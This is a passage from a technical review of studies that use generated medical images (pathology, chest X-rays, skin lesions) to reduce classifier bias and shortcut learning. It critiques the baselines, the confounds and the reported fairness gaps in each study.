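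The statistical test compares the algorithms' average ranks and could easily miss a modest gain. With 11 algorithms and 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, an algorithm has to rank about 3.4 places above ERM on average to count as significantly better. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over many training steps, ranked first for worst-group and overall AUROC but did not reach that threshold. The benchmark doesn't include last-layer retraining.

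Later work on demographic shortcuts found a similar problem with new hospitals. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports that removing these shortcuts narrowed gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere and came with trade-offs in other clinical measures. A generative method therefore needs testing on data from new hospitals, even if it closes the gap at the original one.

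### Pathology, chest X-rays and skin

Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, tested generated images on three medical tasks. The study is now history as far as generators go: its diffusion models made pictures 64 or 96 pixels wide, and a second model enlarged the X-rays and skin images. The method has three steps:

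1. Train a diffusion model on the labelled images, plus unlabelled ones where available.
2. Generate images with the same mix of diagnoses as the training data. If the model also takes a hospital or patient attribute as input, generate each value equally often.
3. Train a classifier with ERM on a mixture of real and generated images.

The diffusion model is conditioned on a vector encoding the diagnosis and, in some versions, the hospital or attribute. For unlabelled images, zeros replace the missing diagnosis.

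Ktena and colleagues used validation data to choose the share of real images. They kept all other settings at the values that worked best for the baseline, which put the generative method at a slight disadvantage in tuning.

| Task | Labelled training data | Generator's input | Generated share | Methods without generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in lymph nodes | 302,436 patches | diagnosis, with or without hospital | 50% | ERM, colour changes |
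| Chest X-rays | 201,055 images | diagnosis | 100% | ERM with different pretraining or augmentation, focal loss |
| Skin conditions | 16,530 cases, before splitting and skewing | diagnosis, with or without sex, age or skin tone | 75% | the same methods, plus oversampling |

Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Oversampling is the only baseline that uses group labels, and it appears only in the skin task. The study includes neither GroupDRO nor last-layer retraining.

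The pathology images come from CAMELYON17, a dataset of lymph node tissue images from five hospitals that stain their slides differently. Three hospitals supplied the training data, one was used to choose the model, and one was used for the final test. On the test hospital, generated images with random colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to ERM without augmentation, but by only 3.2% relative to ERM with colour changes. Colour changes alone must therefore have raised accuracy by about 44%, roughly nine tenths of the 48.5% gain.

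Ktena and colleagues also made skewed versions in which two of the training hospitals supplied only 100 or 1,000 labelled patches. Generated images again beat both baselines and narrowed the accuracy gap between the training hospitals. The paper's text gives the reduction as 20 percentage points, but its table of absolute changes lists 30.0%. On the training hospitals, one to ten labelled patches with generated images did as well as 1,000 without them.

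The unlabelled data may explain part of that efficiency, because the diffusion model trained on another 1.8 million patches that the baselines never used. A network that learned features from those patches without generating images would be a fairer baseline when labels are so scarce. Drawing patches from the three hospitals equally often would have been a simple control for the skew.

The chest X-ray task has no such advantage, since the generator was trained only on labelled images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. The classifier was trained only on generated images. On 17,723 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, a collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), its average AUROC for five conditions was 5.2% higher than the baseline's in relative terms. The gain was 21.1% for an enlarged heart but marginal for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

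The AUROC gap between men and women on the NIH images fell by 0.031 (44.6%), which implies a fall from about 0.070 to 0.039. Balancing the sexes can't explain this, because the generator's only input was the diagnosis. The generated images may have acted as general regularisation. If so, reweighting would not replace them, though better ordinary training might.

The gap between race groups on CheXpert fell by 31.7%, but that figure is less trustworthy because the test data have 15 race labels, including "unknown" and "patient refused", and group sizes range from 6,047 people to 30. Averaging AUROC over five conditions reduces the noise somewhat, but if Ktena and colleagues included the smallest groups, results from a few patients could still determine which group scored best or worst.

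The skin task covers 27 conditions, with images from Hawaii and California. Its hardest test uses 6,639 images from Australia, many showing skin cancer. In the most skewed version, the training set had at most 100 images from the rarer sex. Adding generated images conditioned on diagnosis and sex raised sensitivity for three high-risk cancers by 27.3% on in-distribution data and 63.5% on the Australian images, both relative to the baseline. On the Australian images, the gap between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. The paper's table lists an absolute reduction of 0.044, so the gap probably fell from about five points to less than one.

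Oversampling slightly improved both sensitivity and the gap, but generated images did much better in the Australian test. This is direct evidence for generation over resampling when a group has only 100 images. However, the diffusion model also trained on unlabelled images from Australia and Colombia, the two places used for testing on new populations, while the oversampled classifier trained on no images from either, so the comparison is not clean. With up to 1,000 images from the rarer sex, generated images slightly reduced performance on familiar data.

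The generated skin images didn't have to be very good to help. Three dermatologists judged only half of them clear enough to diagnose. On that half, their first diagnosis was correct 56% of the time, about the same as the 54% dermatologists achieved on real images of the same eight conditions.

Ktena and colleagues suggest that generated images help by making the network's features more alike across places. This can't be the whole explanation, because RandAugment's random colour and shape changes made the features even more alike but did not improve sensitivity on the Australian images.

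### RoentGen-v2

Newer generators give finer control over the patient shown in an image. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) built RoentGen-v2 by adapting Stable Diffusion to about 68,000 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Each prompt gives the patient's age, race and sex, followed by the radiologist's summary of the findings.

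They then wrote prompts for both sexes and four race groups in equal numbers and generated 565,154 X-rays. They used existing classifiers to check each image for age, sex and race, and dropped prompts that kept failing. Each race had 155,928 prompts, and the final dataset has more than 155,000 images each for White, Black and Hispanic patients but only 97,903 for Asian patients. Asian patients had the fewest real training images (2,452), and 37% of their prompts failed, although some of those failures may be mistakes by the race classifier.

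Moroianu and colleagues trained disease classifiers on 66,760 real X-rays, with and without the generated ones, and tested them at the Boston hospital and on four outside collections. The average AUROC over eight labels was:

| Test data | Real only | Real and generated mixed | Generated first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, Boston | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert, Stanford | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
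| NIH, Maryland | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest, Spain | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr, Vietnam | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Two-stage training gave the highest score on every dataset, although it was practically tied with mixing on CheXpert. This agrees with the results for FFR on photographs. After training on generated images, the classifier needed fewer than 10,000 real X-rays to match the baseline trained on all 66,760.

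Moroianu and colleagues measured the AUROC gap between groups defined by two attributes at once, such as Hispanic women. They also measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier labels "No Finding":

| Test data and groups | AUROC gap, real only | AUROC gap, two stages | Underdiagnosis gap, real only | Underdiagnosis gap, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.260 | 0.210 |
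| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.123 | 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 | 0.104 | 0.614 | 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 | 0.085 | 0.434 | 0.346 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.210 | 0.168 | 0.349 | 0.269 |
| PadChest, sex and age | 0.295 | 0.315 | 0.603 | 0.490 |

On PadChest, all eight groups improved, but the AUROC gap widened because the best group gained more than the worst. Judged by the gap alone, this result would look like a failure. On MIMIC-CXR, seven of the eight groups defined by sex and race improved. Asian women showed no significant change, and the gap stayed the same.

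Underdiagnosis depends on a threshold, which Moroianu and colleagues chose separately for each model. A model that calls fewer X-rays normal will miss fewer sick patients in every group, and this can shrink the gap by itself. For example, if the underdiagnosis rates in two groups fall from 60% and 20% to 30% and 10%, the gap halves. More healthy patients may also get false alarms, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the model treats the groups more equally. The higher AUROC in nearly every group is better evidence of real improvement.

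Moroianu and colleagues trained all the classifiers with ERM and did not compare them with resampling, GroupDRO or last-layer retraining. They had enough real images for these comparisons, since even the 2,452 X-rays of Asian patients far outnumber the images DFR uses for the rarest group on Waterbirds or CelebA.

The experiment also does not separate the effect of balance from that of extra training on X-rays. The earlier comparison in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* suggests that balance matters, since skewed generated images did harm. Real X-rays could provide another control. MIMIC-CXR has 377,095 images, and Moroianu and colleagues left out most of them, partly because they show other views of the chest. Training on the omitted images first would show how much of the gain depends on generated images.

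### Skin lesions on darker skin

Collections of skin images contain few pictures of dark skin, so adding generated images is an obvious approach. *DermDiff* (2025) describes a diffusion model that generates such images and tests a classifier that separates benign from malignant lesions in patients grouped by three skin tones. On DDI, one of the test collections, adding generated images did not improve accuracy but did improve F1 and AUROC across skin tones. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, so the classifier may have become better at finding cancers while raising more false alarms. On other collections, it had a higher F1 on darker skin than the models it was compared with.

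The comparison models were trained on real datasets, so the results don't show whether giving more weight to the real images of dark skin would have worked as well. The test patients' skin tones were also predicted, not recorded. If the predictor labels poorly lit skin as dark, some of the gain on darker skin would be a gain on poorly lit photographs.

Generated images may not show the skin type requested. The images in *Towards Facilitated Fairness Assessment of AI-based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2025) show melanomas on six skin types, from very light to very dark, but the skin does not get steadily darker from one type to the next. The paper notes that lighting and camera settings also affect brightness. These images are meant for testing classifiers rather than training them, but the problem applies to both uses. If a prompt for dark skin yields medium skin, a dataset can have balanced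 labels and still lack images of dark skin.

*CAMEO* (2026) outlines the lesion, keeps every pixel inside the outline and replaces the surrounding skin with an artificial texture in each of the six tones. This controls the tone exactly and should preserve the diagnosis if the outline is right. In 4.1% of the images, however, the outline barely overlaps the true lesion, so the new skin may cover the part of the lesion needed for the diagnosis.

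Even if a lesion is outlined perfectly, changing the skin around it from light to dark leaves the lesion as it looked on light skin. Redness and pigment can look different on dark skin, and a classifier can't learn those differences from images where only the surrounding skin has changed. Cutting and pasting caused the same problem in CelebA, where a woman's blond hair kept its volume when pasted into another image. Photographs of real lesions on dark skin remain the better test of whether such images help.

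### Removing devices from chest X-rays

Patients with fluid around the lungs often have tubes or other support devices, so a classifier can learn to link the two. *PRISM* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion with text instructions to remove the device from an image and leave the disease, which can break the link. The original classifier still predicted a device in the edited images, probably because it was relying on the fluid. After retraining with edited images, the classifier correctly predicted that there was no device.

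Because the edited images were used for both training and testing, the result might instead reflect the retrained classifier recognising traces of the editing and associating them with missing devices. Testing on real X-rays of patients with fluid but no device would settle this. These patients are also the minority group that GroupDRO or last-layer retraining would need, so the same X-rays could be used to train a baseline.

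*MedDiME* (2026) tests an editor on removing pacemakers from CheXpert images. A pacemaker is small and has clear edges, so removing one is a good test of whether an editor can change one thing without altering the rest of the image. Successful edits don't establish that a classifier would benefit from training on the edited images.

Chest drains are a harder and more important case. Doctors use them to treat a collapsed lung, so an X-ray with a drain often shows a patient who has already been diagnosed. A classifier that relies on the drain will miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Real images of those patients exist, so a study of drain removal should compare training on its edited images with giving the real ones more weight.

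Other image-editing models address shortcuts between diseases. *RoentMod* (2025) combines existing models, without further training, to add diseases to chest X-rays. Radiologists checked the edited images, and training on them made classifiers rely less on diseases other than the one being predicted. A large pretrained model used without task-specific training had the same shortcuts, so switching to such a model would not be enough to remove them. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested their model, RadCF, on three chest X-ray datasets and report that its edits can be used to detect and reduce a classifier's shortcuts.

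### Generated images against GroupDRO and DFR

Few medical studies of generated images include a group-robust baseline:

| Study | Images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ktena and colleagues | Tissue, chest X-rays, skin | ERM and focal loss; oversampling on skin only |
| Moroianu and colleagues | Chest X-rays | ERM |
| *DermDiff* | Skin | Training on real datasets |
| *PRISM* | Chest X-rays | The classifier before retraining |
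| Bender and colleagues | Tissue | GroupDRO, DFR and three other methods |

Goel and colleagues also compared CAMEL with GroupDRO on skin lesions, but their gain may come mostly from a shifted threshold.

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, provide the most direct medical comparison. Their method, CFKD, uses a classifier's mistakes to decide what to generate:

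1. Edit a training image with a diffusion model until the classifier changes its prediction.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or another network, whether the image now really shows the other class.
3. If it doesn't, add the edited image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier has learned to associate one hospital's purple stain with cancer. The editor may turn a healthy sample purple, which makes the classifier predict cancer. The teacher still labels the tissue healthy, so the image becomes a new training example of healthy purple tissue, which was rare.

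Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images from CAMELYON17, with hospital and diagnosis strongly linked. They also used 1,507 images of follicles in rat ovaries, where the task is to recognise the stage of growth and size is the spurious attribute. The smallest follicle group has 117 images. Accuracy averaged over the four groups was:

| Method | CAMELYON17 | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 55.3% | 65.9% |
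| Diffusion augmentation without steering | 55.3% | 65.9% |
| DFR | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| GroupDRO | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 83.9% |

CFKD beats GroupDRO by 6.1 points on CAMELYON17 and by 4.7 on the follicle dataset. But RR-ClArC, which generates no images and penalises the network for responding to the spurious attribute, does best on CAMELYON17. Diffusion images that aren't targeted at the classifier's mistakes give no improvement on either dataset. The results have no ± values, and an average over groups can hide poor accuracy in the worst group.

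The methods also received different outside help. GroupDRO, DFR and RR-ClArC received perfect group labels. CFKD received none, but its teacher in these experiments was a network trained on additional data without the spurious link. Refitting the classifier's last layer on that additional data would be a better baseline for CFKD than DFR on the skewed set. CFKD also depends heavily on its teacher. On a simple artificial dataset, a teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier to chance accuracy.

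The choice of editor matters just as much. Bender and colleagues obtained the scores above with an editor they developed. On CAMELYON17, two older editors lowered accuracy from 55.3% to 50.8% and 48.4%, and a third left it unchanged.

Bender and colleagues also ran CFKD with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. This tests whether generated images still help when the classifier has strong features of its own:

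| Network, on CAMELYON17 | Original | DFR | CFKD | CFKD minus DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained from scratch | 55.3% | 71.9% | 78.7% | 6.8 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% | 2.3 |
| UNI, frozen, with a new last layer | 70.6% | 73.6% | 75.2% | 1.6 |

The advantage over DFR shrinks from 6.8 points to 1.6 with frozen UNI features, which suggests that good pretraining replaces much of what the generated images add. However, the small network trained from scratch still scores best. This is surprising because a pathology model like UNI should do better with only 1,000 training images, so the UNI versions may not have had the best settings.

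About six months later, two of the same researchers, Delzer and Bender (2026), returned to the comparison in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They ran GroupDRO and DFR once with true group labels and once with estimated ones, and gave the validation set the same skew as the training set. CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. Both researchers also worked on CFKD, so an independent team still needs to confirm the result.

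GroupDRO normally trains the network from the start, but they applied it to a classifier that was already biased, so its scores may be lower than they could be. They also found that the validation set had too few minority images to choose settings reliably. A hospital with only a handful of such patients may therefore be unable to tune GroupDRO carefully. Generated images don't remove this difficulty, because the hospital would still need real patients from the rare group to test whether the images helped.
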